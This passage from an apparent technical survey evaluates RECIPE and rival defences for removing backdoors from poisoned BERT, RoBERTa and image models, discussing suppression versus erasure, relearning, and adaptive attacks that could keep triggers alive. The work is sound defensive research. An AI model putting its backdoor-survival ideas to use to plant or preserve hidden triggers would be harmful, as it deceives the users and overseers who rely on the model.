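*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that searches for triggers and then trains the model to ignore them, reports the ASR of a clean BERT that was never poisoned. On AG News, it was 5.62%, slightly more than the 5.32% that remained after RECIPE removed BadPre. On SST-2, it was 8.02%, compared with 12.72% for the RECIPE-treated model. The clean model was also 2.5 points more accurate on SST-2, which could account for about half of that gap. The comparison is approximate because the triggers and the fine-tuning differed.

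The rest of the gap is small in absolute terms. If Zhu and colleagues used the full SST-2 test set, with about half the sentences in each class, an MASR of 12.72% means roughly 116 sentences received the wrong label. Evenly spread errors would produce about 90. The MASR is also the highest of ten results, one for each combination of five triggers and two labels, so it tends to exceed the typical error rate even if no trigger works.

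Uneven errors of this size occur in clean models. Zhang and colleagues searched for tokens that would mislead an unpoisoned BERT and reported success rates of 13.0% towards the positive label and 6.3% towards the negative one, with 93.6% clean accuracy. These figures are on the high side because the tokens were chosen to mislead and the rates are the best over several fine-tuning runs. Still, RECIPE's result against BadPre is consistent with the triggers no longer having any effect.

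### Suppression or erasure

A trigger can stop working even though the model still contains most of the mechanism behind it. In that case the treatment has only suppressed the backdoor, and a little further training might bring it back.

The neuron counts raise this possibility. In the POR-poisoned BERT, for example, the number of neurons that activated only on SST-2 inputs containing the trigger fell by only about half, from 1,455 to 749.

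These counts cannot distinguish suppression from erasure without a baseline, and Zhu and colleagues do not give the count for a BERT that was never poisoned. If that count were close to 749, the remaining neurons would be normal for a clean model.

A more direct test is to retrain the treated model on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. Models treated with two of the best defences regained average attack success rates of about 82% and 85%. Clean models given the same retraining did not pick up the backdoor, so the treated models must have retained part of it.

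Language models show a similar pattern. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a model while its original weights stay frozen. Removing the direction most closely tied to the trigger from each part of a Qwen2.5 adapter cut the ASR from 60.4% to zero. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the ASR rose above 90%. The loss during that epoch was 0.399, compared with 2.270 for an adapter trained from scratch, so the treated adapter had a large head start.

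Retraining for too long hides this difference. In Fu and Gao's experiment, two epochs on the five examples planted the backdoor in the clean base model too. A relearning test therefore needs a clean model for comparison and must measure the difference early in retraining.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a comparable test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes both images and text. In models treated with two pruning methods, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly when the defence had removed the weight directions the attack used.

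None of these experiments included RECIPE. It changes many more weights than a defence that removes one direction from an adapter, so it may leave less of the backdoor behind. But smaller weights are not evidence that the backdoor is gone. Fu and Gao took a harmless adapter that partly resisted poisoning, with an ASR of 41.7% after two epochs, and randomly rotated its weights, which changed their directions but not their overall size. The ASR then reached 100%. The resistance had depended on the directions of the weights, which their norm does not measure.

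RECIPE has not been tested by treating a poisoned BERT and a clean BERT identically, retraining both on the same few poisoned examples, and comparing how fast they learn the backdoor. The result would matter most to users who later fine-tune on data that an attacker can influence. Even if the attacker cannot influence that data, a suppressed backdoor may be exploitable. Min and colleagues trained a generator of small image changes that reactivated backdoors in treated classifiers without altering their weights. Text cannot be changed continuously as images can, so an attacker would need a different method for BERT.

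## Which weights the penalty should pull towards

RECIPE's penalty pulls weights towards zero. A penalty could instead pull them towards the received weights or clean reference weights, or push them away from the received weights.

RECIPE starts training from the possibly poisoned weights that the defender received, but its loss contains neither those weights nor the weights from before the poisoning. The common description of RECIPE as regularisation towards the "original weights" is therefore wrong, whichever set the phrase refers to. The mistake is easy to make because the clean-text loss keeps many useful weights near their received values.

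### Four choices in a model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights. The first, w₁, does all the useful work, and the second, w₂, serves only the backdoor. The clean loss is ½(w₁ − 1)², the received weights are (1, 1), and the weights before the poisoning were (1, 0). A squared penalty of strength λ that pulls towards a target (t₁, t₂) gives the total loss

L = ½(w₁ − 1)² + (λ/2)·[(w₁ − t₁)² + (w₂ − t₂)²]

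Setting both derivatives to zero gives

w₁ = (1 + λt₁)/(1 + λ) and w₂ = t₂

The clean loss does not depend on w₂, so even a weak penalty pulls w₂ all the way to its target, and the choice of target determines what happens to the backdoor.

| Penalty | Final weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Towards zero | (1/(1 + λ), 0) | Removes the backdoor, weakens the useful weight |
| Towards the received weights | (1, 1) | Changes nothing |
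| Towards clean reference weights | (1, 0) | Removes the backdoor, keeps the useful weight |
| Away from the received weights | No fixed end point | Moves w₂, but may enlarge it |

With λ = 0.5, the pull towards zero leaves w₁ at 0.67. RECIPE does not square the norm. With an unsquared norm, the result would be (1 − λ, 0) for any λ below 1, so w₁ would be 0.5 at λ = 0.5.

Pushing the weights away from their received values reverses the sign of the penalty, so the gradient for w₂ becomes −λ(w₂ − 1). The gradient is zero at the received value of 1, but any small disturbance grows. Starting from 0.99, w₂ falls through zero to negative values, while starting from 1.01 it grows without limit and the backdoor gets stronger. The useful weight stays at 1 only if λ is below 1, because a stronger penalty overcomes the clean loss.

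Clean reference weights do so well in this example because they already contain everything the model needs. With λ = 1, the penalty would leave w₁ at 0.9 if its reference value were 0.8. If its reference value were 0, w₁ would end at 0.5, the same as with a pull towards zero. The advantage of clean reference weights over zero therefore depends on how much of the useful ability they already contain.

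### Why the received weights are a poor anchor

Pulling towards earlier weights is a standard technique in continual learning, where a model learns several tasks in turn and should not forget the old ones. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (2022) gives the general form of the penalty:

λ · Σ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the previous task, and Iᵢ measures how important the weight was for that task.

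For a poisoned model, the backdoor is one of the old tasks. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) treats it this way from the attacker's side, with the backdoor as the first task and the victim's clean fine-tuning as the second. A defender who penalises distance from the received weights helps preserve the backdoor along with the model's ordinary abilities. If every weight counts equally, a change that would disable the trigger receives the same penalty as a change of the same size that would damage the model's grammar.

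Measuring importance on clean text is not enough to remove the backdoor. In the two-weight model, w₂ would have an importance of zero, so the penalty would no longer hold it in place. But the clean loss would not move it either, so it would stay at 1. The defender would need something else to move it, such as a pull towards zero on the unimportant weights. Together, they would reach (1, 0) without any clean reference, provided that the backdoor does not share weights with ordinary language.

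Anchoring to the received weights should do very little harm to a model that was never poisoned, because it keeps the weights close to their starting values. This also makes it useless against a backdoor, which is already present in those values.

### Mixing clean weights back in

The methods that use clean reference weights replace weights instead of adding a penalty, then repair the model with a little training. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, assume that an attacker has taken the official BERT, fine-tuned it on poisoned data for one task, and published the result. The defender wants a model for the same task but has only a small set of clean labelled examples, usually 64. The defender can still download the official BERT and trusts it.

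Fine-mixing keeps a random share ρ of the received weights and resets the rest to their values in the official BERT:

w_mix = w_clean ⊙ (1 − m) + w_received ⊙ m

The mask m is 1 for every weight to keep and 0 for every weight to reset, and ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on the labelled examples. On SST-2, with a trigger word, the best share of weights to keep was about 0.2, so roughly four-fifths came from the clean model.

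A separate step deals with triggers stored in the word vectors. An attacker's poisoned data contains the trigger far more often than normal text does, so the trigger's vector moves unusually far for such a rare word. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues divide how far each word's vector has moved by the logarithm of the word's normal frequency, then reset the vectors of the 200 highest-scoring words. In their example, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

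Fine-mixing was tested on SST-2 against seven attacks that used trigger words or trigger sentences. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 100% before treatment and stayed there after fine-tuning on 64 clean examples. Fine-mixing cut it to 16.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.70% to 89.53%. Ordinary errors could account for about 10 points of the remaining ASR. The backdoored weights were still worth using, since a clean BERT fine-tuned on the same 64 examples reached only 76.10% accuracy.

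Fine-mixing did worse on tasks that compare two sentences. After treatment, the ASR of one trigger sentence was still 88.71% on the question-pair dataset QQP and 86.02% on the question-answering dataset QNLI. On QNLI, the ASR stayed above 70% whatever share of the weights was kept. The Fine-mixing paper suggests that no point between the clean and the poisoned weights was both accurate and free of the backdoor. With more data (512 labelled examples), the ASR fell to 37.75% on QQP and 21.85% on QNLI. The QNLI figure is close to the model's error rate on clean data, which was about 20%.

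### Resetting only the suspicious weights

Random mixing throws away useful weights along with harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, proposed Fine-purifying, which estimates how likely each weight is to be poisoned. It starts from the distance δᵢ between the received value and the clean one, and computes the score

rᵢ = δᵢ²/Hᵢ

Hᵢ is the curvature of the clean loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves. The method estimates it from squared gradients on the clean examples. According to the theory behind the method, a weight's expected squared movement in ordinary fine-tuning is proportional to this curvature. A weight is therefore suspicious if it has moved far but the clean task hardly depends on it. In the two-weight model, w₂ has moved by 1 and its curvature is zero, so its score is infinite.

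The method turns the score into a probability pᵢ that the weight is clean, then sets the weight to

wᵢ = w_clean,ᵢ + pᵢ·δᵢ

A weight that is certainly clean keeps its received value, and one that is certainly poisoned returns to its reference value. A short fine-tuning run follows, using eight labelled examples per class.

Across four datasets, two attacks, and both BERT and RoBERTa, Fine-purifying cut the average ASR from 98.79% to 23.60%. Fine-mixing cut it to 36.48%, with slightly lower clean accuracy. Fine-purifying still failed in some cases. On QQP, for example, it left the ASR of a trigger word in BERT at 60.97%.

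Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested a version that moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to the clean model. Its ASR was 35.89%, almost the same as with random mixing, so most of the gain from Fine-purifying comes from choosing which weights to reset. If training stopped partway, a uniform penalty towards clean reference weights would do much the same to weights that don't affect the clean loss.

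Both parts of the score matter for that choice. Using distance alone left an ASR of 38.10%, and using curvature alone left 63.28%. When the attack changed only the trigger's word vector, so that the poisoned weights were known, the full score ranked 98.7% of them in the top 1%, compared with 95.4% for distance alone and none for curvature alone. Distance from a clean model is therefore a strong sign of poisoning by itself, at least for an attack that makes large changes in one place. An attacker who expects this defence can keep the changes small by training with a penalty that pulls towards the clean weights. In a test of such an attack, the average ASR after Fine-purifying was 19.25%.

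### Zero compared with clean weights

Both studies also tested a version of pruning, which sets weights to zero and then fine-tunes the model. This is the closest they come to comparing the two targets. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues adjusted each method to keep SST-2 accuracy above 89%. Under that limit, pruning left the ASR at 100% for all seven attacks, while fine-mixing without the word-vector step left it at about 25% on average.

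Adding the word-vector step to pruning lowered its average ASR to 62.03%, but four of the attacks still succeeded every time. The added step resets word vectors to clean values, and the improvement came entirely from the three attacks that tamper with those vectors, whose ASR fell to about 11% on average. Setting weights to zero in the rest of the network apparently contributed very little.

Pruning could remove the backdoor in their trigger-word test, but only when fewer than a fifth of the weights remained. Accuracy at that level of pruning must have been below the 89% limit, or they would have chosen that setting. A possible reason, based on the two-weight model, is that setting a useful weight to zero usually lowers accuracy more than returning it to a value that already worked for general language. A defender with clean weights can therefore reset many more weights for the same loss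 of accuracy.

In the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, pruning left an average attack success rate of about 80%, compared with 36% for Fine-mixing, at roughly equal accuracy. These results favour clean reference weights over zero as the target, but the comparison is uneven because pruning selects weights by size, while Fine-mixing selects them at random.

These results also don't show that RECIPE would fail on the same models. Pruning sets weights to zero in one step and relies on a few dozen labelled examples to repair the damage. RECIPE shrinks weights gradually, and the clean-text loss can protect useful weights throughout.

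### Moving away from the received weights

A defender without clean weights still knows one point to avoid, which is the poisoned weights they received. Wei and colleagues built Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) on this idea. They fine-tuned poisoned image classifiers on clean data, then moved the weights in a straight line past the point where fine-tuning had stopped. Most of the backdoors still worked at that point, but a little further along the line the ASR fell substantially and the clean loss hardly changed. They concluded that the received weights lie in a "backdoor region", where the loss on both clean and triggered inputs is low, and that ordinary fine-tuning stops before the weights leave it.

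D3 therefore maximises distance from the received weights for as long as the model remains accurate. It minimises

−d(θ_s, θ_received,s) + λ · max(0, L_clean − ε)

where θ_s is a chosen part of the model, d is the distance and L_clean is the loss on labelled clean examples. The second term is zero until the clean loss exceeds the limit ε, which they set to 0.1.

They give a short mathematical argument for moving away from the received weights. If these weights are at a minimum of the loss on triggered inputs, moving them cannot initially lower that loss and should raise it in most directions. But the argument does not rule out flat directions, in which the backdoor keeps working however far the weights move. For instance, doubling every weight in a final classification layer without biases doubles all the scores, so the highest-scoring label stays the same.

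D3 deals with this case by constraining the norm of the chosen weights, so they can change direction but cannot simply grow. The constraint also resolves the ambiguity in the two-weight model, where the received weights (1, 1) have a norm of √2. If w₁ stays at 1 and the norm may not exceed √2, the farthest point is (1, −1), where the trigger pushes the output in the opposite direction. RECIPE instead reduces the norm and does not measure distance from the received weights.

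On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the defender had a clean set 5% the size of the original training set. One attack, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image, had an ASR of 99.92% before treatment and 96.11% after ordinary fine-tuning. After D3 it was 0.22%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 93.47% to 92.29%. The result depends on λ, the weight on the clean loss. Raising λ from 10 to 40 increased accuracy by half a point but left the attack's ASR at 23.36%.

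Wei and colleagues also trained backdoors to sit in wide, flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. D3 kept the ASR below 3% for all three attacks they tried, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it between 16% and 83%.

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. D3 trained the whole network, but it measured distance and constrained the norm only in the linear layers. In the network used for the CIFAR-10 results, the only linear layer is the final one, which assigns the label. A pre-trained BERT has no such layer when the platform receives it, so a defender would have to choose other layers and use a loss on plain text. The experiments do not show whether D3 would still work with those changes.

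### Forgetting and relearning

Another way to move away from the received weights is to damage the model deliberately and then retrain it. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) first train the model on clean examples with random wrong labels until its accuracy collapses, then train it on correct labels until it recovers 97% of its earlier accuracy. Their method, SEAM, uses neither clean reference weights nor a penalty.

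Wrong labels change the model because they create large errors. In a standard approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights, the change in its outputs is proportional to the gap between the labels and its current predictions. When a well-trained model is given correct labels, this gap is almost zero, so its outputs barely change. Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove that, under this approximation, random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible from a given set of clean inputs. They also argue that relearning restores the ordinary task but not the backdoor, because the clean examples resemble ordinary inputs more closely than they resemble triggered ones.

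This reasoning holds only if the backdoor shares weights with the ordinary task. In the two-weight model, training on wrong labels would move w₁ away from 1 and relearning would bring it back, but w₂ would stay at 1 because it has no effect on clean inputs. SEAM should therefore be weakest against a completely separate backdoor, which is the easiest kind to remove with a pull towards zero.

In their image classifiers, the tasks evidently did overlap. In a small test, the ASR fell slightly faster than clean accuracy as the share of wrong labels increased. On a ResNet18 classifier for CIFAR-10, the full method cut the ASR of two attacks from 100% to 2.10% and 3.17%, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. It used data equal to 0.1% of the original training set in size for forgetting and 10% for relearning.

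They also treated text models from TrojAI, a US government competition on detecting backdoors, using clean data equal to about 0.1% of the training set. They report fidelity, which is the clean accuracy after treatment minus the ASR, all divided by the original accuracy. It averaged 88.30% and 89.16% in two rounds on sentiment. For a model that started at 90% accuracy and lost none of it, a score of 88.30% would mean an ASR of about 10.5%, close to its ordinary 10% error rate on a two-class task.

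In those two rounds, however, the attacker trained only a classifier on top of the frozen pre-trained language model, so the backdoor was entirely in the classifier. A third round, on recognising names in text, is more relevant because the attacker's training also changed the language model. The average fidelity in that round was 92.65%.

SEAM would be harder to apply to a task-agnostic backdoor. In an image network that Zhu, Tang and colleagues examined, forgetting mostly changed the layers near the output, so a backdoor in the earlier layers of a pre-trained model might survive. The platform also has no task labels to scramble. It could train the model to predict random words in place of masked ones, but restoring general language ability afterwards would probably take far more text than restoring accuracy on one classification task.

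### Whether clean reference weights exist

Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying assume that the attacker started from a clean public model, which is true of many fine-tuned models. The defender does not need exactly the same version. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the original BERT with one adapted to financial text, the average attack success rate after Fine-purifying fell from 28.80% to 26.54%. When they replaced the original RoBERTa with one adapted to legal text, it rose from 18.40% to 26.98%. The substitute must still be clean and have the same architecture and size.

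If the base model itself was poisoned, the supposedly clean reference in the two-weight example is (1, 1), the same as the received weights. Pulling towards it protects the backdoor. Fine-purifying would also miss the poisoned weights, because they have not moved from the reference and so have low scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove a backdoor already present in the initial weights.

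The platform that RECIPE was designed for may or may not have clean reference weights. NeuBA, POR and BadPre all start from a clean BERT, so reference weights existed for the models in Zhu and colleagues' tests. But a user who only wants a general-purpose BERT can download the clean one and ignore the upload. Repair is worthwhile when the upload has something extra, such as knowledge of a specialised field, but a reference that lacks this knowledge will pull the model away from it.

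A new architecture, or a model poisoned during its original pre-training, may have no clean version. While pre-training Gaperon, for example, its developers deliberately planted triggers that switch its output language (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). The same paper, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, lists a benign reference model among the things that removal methods typically need, along with knowledge of the trigger or substantial computing power.

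Pulling the weights towards zero needs no reference, and RECIPE also works without task labels, which D3 and SEAM require in the forms tested. This approach therefore best suits the platform's position, even though the two-weight model and the pruning results both suggest that a trustworthy reference would preserve more ability.

None of the language-model experiments discussed here, including those from 2025 and 2026, trains the same poisoned model with each of the four penalties. A fair comparison would use one poisoned BERT and one set of clean texts, adjust the strength of each penalty until clean accuracy was equal, and then measure the ASR.

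## Results against different attacks on BERT-sized models

Zhu and colleagues ran their main tests on three BERT models, one poisoned with each of POR, BadPre and NeuBA, and on a RoBERTa model poisoned with NeuBA. All four were official releases.

They fine-tuned each treated model on SST-2 (sentiment), HSOL (hateful or offensive tweets) and AG News (four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology). For AG News they used only 11,106 training examples. Judging by Shen and colleagues' tests, that is too few for fine-tuning alone to remove the backdoors.

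### Removal of POR, BadPre and NeuBA

The table gives the MASR in percent, before and after RECIPE.

| Model and attack | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, POR | 100 → 15.18 | 99.92 → 6.17 | 97.39 → 10.91 | 99.10 → 10.75 |
| BERT, BadPre | 99.34 → 12.72 | 99.04 → 5.29 | 98.84 → 5.32 | 99.07 → 7.78 |
| BERT, NeuBA | 100 → 12.28 | 100 → 5.45 | 99.63 → 6.56 | 99.88 → 8.10 |
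| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 100 → 12.39 | 100 → 5.53 | 100 → 18.60 | 100 → 12.17 |

The best-known result is in the row for NeuBA on BERT, where the average MASR fell from 99.88% to 8.10%. Zhu and colleagues call this an average attack success rate in their abstract, but the AASR fell from 89.36% to 7.26%.

Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points at most, on SST-2 for the BERT with NeuBA. RoBERTa gained half a point on HSOL.

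Ordinary errors do not explain all of the remaining attack success. On AG News, the treated RoBERTa was 89.92% accurate, so evenly spread errors would give an MASR of about 3.4%. Its MASR was actually 18.60%, and its AASR was 9.39%. If RoBERTa had six triggers, as BERT did, the other five triggers averaged about 7.5%. One trigger therefore probably still worked on some inputs.

Of the three attacks on BERT, POR remained the most effective after treatment. Its MASR of 10.91% on AG News is about twice the 5.62% that Zhao and colleagues measured on an unpoisoned BERT. When Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 clean texts instead of 20,000, POR's MASR on SST-2 rose to 23.32%, although the AASR was only 13.29%. POR also received the shortest treatment, so longer training might have removed more of it.

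### Comparison with pruning

Zhu and colleagues compared RECIPE with three versions of Fine-Pruning, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced for backdoors in dormant neurons. The defender runs clean text through the model and sets the weights and biases of the least active neurons to zero. The versions differ in how many of BERT's 36,864 intermediate neurons they remove:

- Last-layer pruning removes all 3,072 neurons in the last intermediate dense layer.
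- Moderate pruning removes a third of the neurons, chosen from all the layers.
- Aggressive pruning removes half of them for POR and BadPre, and two-thirds for NeuBA.

Each cell gives the MASR after last-layer, moderate and aggressive pruning, in that order.

| Model and attack | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, POR | 100 / 98.03 / 63.60 | 100 / 7.38 / 5.93 | 98.00 / 7.14 / 6.72 |
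| BERT, BadPre | 22.00 / 49.61 / 19.58 | 83.32 / 12.51 / 5.45 | 47.96 / 49.19 / 4.74 |
| BERT, NeuBA | 100 / 100 / 65.90 | 100 / 88.29 / 7.54 | 98.70 / 70.65 / 7.81 |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 100 / 100 / 73.46 | 100 / 100 / 27.91 | 100 / 100 / 98.23 |

Aggressive pruning had a lower MASR than RECIPE in three cases: POR on HSOL, POR on AG News and BadPre on AG News. Two of these differences are less than 0.6 points, but for POR on AG News the MASR was 6.72% with aggressive pruning and 10.91% with RECIPE, with almost equal clean accuracy (90.46% and 90.54%). Even moderate pruning did better than RECIPE in that case.

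But a platform releases a single model for all tasks, and the pruned BERT that looked clean on HSOL and AG News had an MASR of 63.60% on SST-2. RECIPE was the only treatment that worked reasonably well on all three tasks. The pruning results show that a low ASR on two tasks does not prove that a backdoor is gone, and RECIPE's results on three tasks do not prove it either.

Last-layer pruning worked unusually well against BadPre on SST-2. It reduced the MASR to 22.00% without loss of accuracy, whereas moderate pruning left it at 49.61%. Last-layer pruning removes every neuron in one layer, including those that are active on clean text. Part of the backdoor may have depended on such neurons, which moderate pruning would have kept.

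Zhu and colleagues varied the number of pruned neurons and RECIPE's training time according to the attack, which gives both methods an advantage that a real defender would not have.

### Phrases as triggers

To test triggers more natural than symbols and letter strings, Zhu and colleagues used POR to poison a BERT model with five trigger phrases: "last weekend", "at noon", "at dawn", "in the morning" and "after midnight". RECIPE cut the MASR from 98.24% to 7.22% on HSOL, but only from 98.03% to 23.57% on SST-2. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 90.83%, so ordinary errors would explain about 9 points of the remaining 23.57%.

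Phrase triggers may be harder to remove because the model must also recognise the phrases in ordinary text, so the clean loss protects some of the weights that the trigger uses. Ordinary uses of the phrase during cleaning may also do little to weaken the backdoor, because POR controls the output vector of the special first token, while the masked-word loss depends directly only on the output vectors of the masked words.

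### An attacker who knows about the penalty

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. Zhu and colleagues poisoned a BERT with POR again, this time adding RECIPE's weight penalty to the attacker's training. They then treated the model with RECIPE.

| | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASR before treatment | 100 | 100 | 88.32 |
| MASR after treatment | 16.94 | 6.01 | 4.49 |
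| Clean accuracy after treatment | 90.88 | 95.31 | 90.84 |

The defence held, but this is a weak test. Consider a single weight that serves only the backdoor. The attacker's loss holds it near 1 with strength k, and the penalty pulls it towards zero with strength p. While the attacker trains, the weight settles where the two balance:

k(w − 1) + p·w = 0, so w = k/(k + p)

If k is nine times p, the weight settles at 0.9. When the defender takes over, the attacker's loss is gone, so k becomes zero and the penalty shrinks the weight to zero. Training with the penalty therefore gives the backdoor no obvious protection against the same penalty later.

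The penalty may have weakened the attack. Before treatment, the model trained with the penalty had an AASR of 60.52% on AG News, compared with 67.71% for the released POR model, and 83.85% on HSOL, compared with 99.02%. The two models came from separate training runs, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the difference.

A stronger attacker would tie the trigger to neurons that the model needs for ordinary language, so that training on the clean loss would preserve the backdoor. They could also run a few steps of RECIPE during poisoning, measure how well the trigger still works, and adjust the weights so that it survives. Zhu and colleagues tried neither, and they ran the adaptive test only for POR on BERT. Their result rules out one simple countermeasure but provides little evidence about an attacker who optimises against the whole procedure.

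### A later test on nine tasks

Zhao and colleagues included RECIPE as a baseline when they tested Patronus. They poisoned new BERT models with NeuBA and two versions of POR, using six triggers, and fine-tuned them on nine datasets. One version of Patronus trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger words that Patronus has found. It also trains the model to match the output of a frozen copy of the model, as received, on clean text. Like RECIPE, this version needs no task labels.

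The table gives the ASR for the second version of POR. (For NeuBA and the first version of POR, five of RECIPE's nine results are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.)

| Dataset | Untreated | RECIPE | Patronus | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.55 | 18.17 | 8.96 | 8.02 |
| IMDB | 99.67 | 15.31 | 8.99 | 9.25 |
| OLID | 100 | 54.51 | 45.56 | 30.90 |
| Twitter | 99.65 | 12.51 | 8.15 | 7.36 |
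| Enron | 35.37 | 6.94 | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| Ling | 98.11 | 4.98 | 5.15 | 4.12 |
| SST-5 | 99.98 | 52.13 | 30.71 | 25.29 |
| AG News | 91.39 | 13.94 | 3.46 | 5.62 |
| Yelp | 95.43 | 11.03 | 8.19 | 12.13 |

On SST-2 and AG News, RECIPE did only slightly worse than in the original tests. The new finding is that it left the ASR above 50% on both OLID, which contains offensive tweets, and SST-5, which grades sentiment on a five-point scale. Even a clean model makes many errors on these tasks, but the treated model's ASR was 24 points higher than the clean model's on OLID and 27 points higher on SST-5. Lost accuracy cannot explain these gaps, because the treated model was as accurate as the clean one on OLID (84.07%) and less than two points worse on SST-5.

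A weakened backdoor may matter more on tasks such as SST-5, where a clean BERT is right only 52% of the time. If the trigger still shifts the output vector slightly, it will change the label only when the model is already close to choosing another one, which is probably the case for many SST-5 inputs. Zhu and colleagues chose three tasks with clean accuracies above 90%, so their tests may have missed a remaining effect.

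RECIPE still lowered ASR much more than the other baselines did, to an average of 21% over the nine tasks, compared with 46% for pruning and 91% for the untreated model. Patronus averaged 13%, close to the 11% of a BERT that was never poisoned. But Patronus depends on finding trigger words, so it would probably miss a trigger based on writing style or sentence structure. Longer treatment might have narrowed the gap between RECIPE and Patronus if Zhao and colleagues gave RECIPE only the 4 epochs that Zhu and colleagues had used against POR.

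### When the treated model stays frozen

In all these tests, the user fine-tunes every weight of the treated model. Many users instead freeze the model and train only small added modules, which saves memory. Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, tested RECIPE on models trained this way. They poisoned a RoBERTa with POR, treated it, and then trained it on SST-2 with three kinds of module: adapters (small extra layers), LoRA weights, and prefixes (trainable vectors placed before the input).

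| Added module | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy after RECIPE | MASR, untreated | MASR after RECIPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 92.26 | 90.72 | 100 | 51.85 |
| LoRA | 93.30 | 89.68 | 100 | 39.77 |
| Prefix | 92.26 | 89.79 | 100 | 11.22 |

RECIPE left a working backdoor in two of the three cases. Kim and colleagues limited the treatment to a length that should reduce accuracy by about two points. They explain that full fine-tuning can repair the damage from shrinking the weights but training only small modules cannot, so the defender has to stop earlier.

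Full fine-tuning may also help disable what remains of the backdoor after RECIPE has weakened it, because it updates all the weights again. Zhu and colleagues measured attack success only after three epochs of full fine-tuning, so their results reflect the effect of both steps. However, they did not test POR on RoBERTa, so some of the difference could come from the combination of attack and model.

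Obliviate, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, leaves the poisoned model unchanged and adds two terms to the user's training loss. One penalises strong attention to individual words, because triggers attract unusually high attention. The other rewards large weights in the added modules, which the attacker never touched, so that these modules have more influence on the output. RECIPE instead shrinks weights that the attacker may have changed.

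On SST-2, Obliviate lowered the MASR of POR to 2.96% with adapters, 9.07% with LoRA and 3.12% with prefixes, with accuracy at about 91%. It lowered the MASR of BadPre to 3.18% or less. Some of these results are below the models' ordinary error rates, so Kim and colleagues apparently exclude ordinary errors from their measure. If so, the trigger accounts for all of the 51.85% after RECIPE.

A platform cannot apply Obliviate for its users because Obliviate works during training on the final task. Combining the two methods lowered the MASR with LoRA to 4.91%, but also lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points. With adapters, the combination gave a slightly higher MASR than Obliviate alone.

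### Other defences against BadPre

Later work confirms that BadPre survives ordinary fine-tuning. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, poisoned their own BERT with the attack and fine-tuned it on SST-2 for three epochs. The ASR was still 99.1%. They did not test RECIPE, but they compared several other defences:

| Defence | What it does | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
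| MEFT | Adds training that makes the model less certain, then fine-tunes it | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| RAP | Filters inputs by how predictions respond to small changes | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| PURE | Prunes attention heads and evens out attention | 76.0 | 93.2 |
| ONION | Deletes words that make a sentence improbable | 20.8 | 93.0 |
| X-GRAAD | Finds and misspells the most suspicious word | 0.3 | 92.2 |

MEFT and PURE are the two defences that change the model, and neither removed the backdoor. PURE's result is informative because PURE edits attention layers, which RECIPE leaves frozen in BERT. RECIPE's MASR of 12.72% on the released BadPre model looks much better than either result, though the poisoned weights and the measures differ.

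A defence that works well against one task-agnostic attack may not work as well against another. Das and colleagues' X-GRAAD checks each input as it arrives. It scores every word by how much attention the word receives and how strongly the prediction depends on it. If the highest score is unusual, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in that word. This worked very well against BadPre, but when Zhao and colleagues tried X-GRAAD against the second version of POR, the ASR on SST-2 was still 90.48%.

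### Image models and CLIP

Zhu and colleagues also applied RECIPE to two image models, VGG and ViT, that they had poisoned with NeuBA. VGG is a convolutional network, and ViT has the same basic design as BERT but processes pieces of an image. The clean data were 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, so this version of RECIPE used labels, but not those of the later tasks. Every MASR was above 99% before treatment, and the table gives the values afterwards. The CLIP row is for a model that matches images with captions.

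| Model | Waste | CatDog | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 19.51 | 9.44 | 3.33 | 3.09 |
| ViT | 67.99 | 13.76 | 20.72 | 3.40 |
| CLIP | 18.44 | 6.80 | 1.45 | 3.76 |

The clear failure is ViT on Waste, a dataset of photographs of rubbish. The AASR was 24.92%, so most triggers had lost much of their effect, but at least one still worked on two-thirds of the images. The result for ViT on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, is also worse than it looks, because the model was 99.79% accurate and ordinary errors can explain almost none of the 20.72% attack success rate.

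Zhu and colleagues poisoned CLIP's image encoder and then trained on 10,000 captioned images from COCO. The attack largely failed afterwards, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.07% to 92.74%, the largest drop in any of the image tests.

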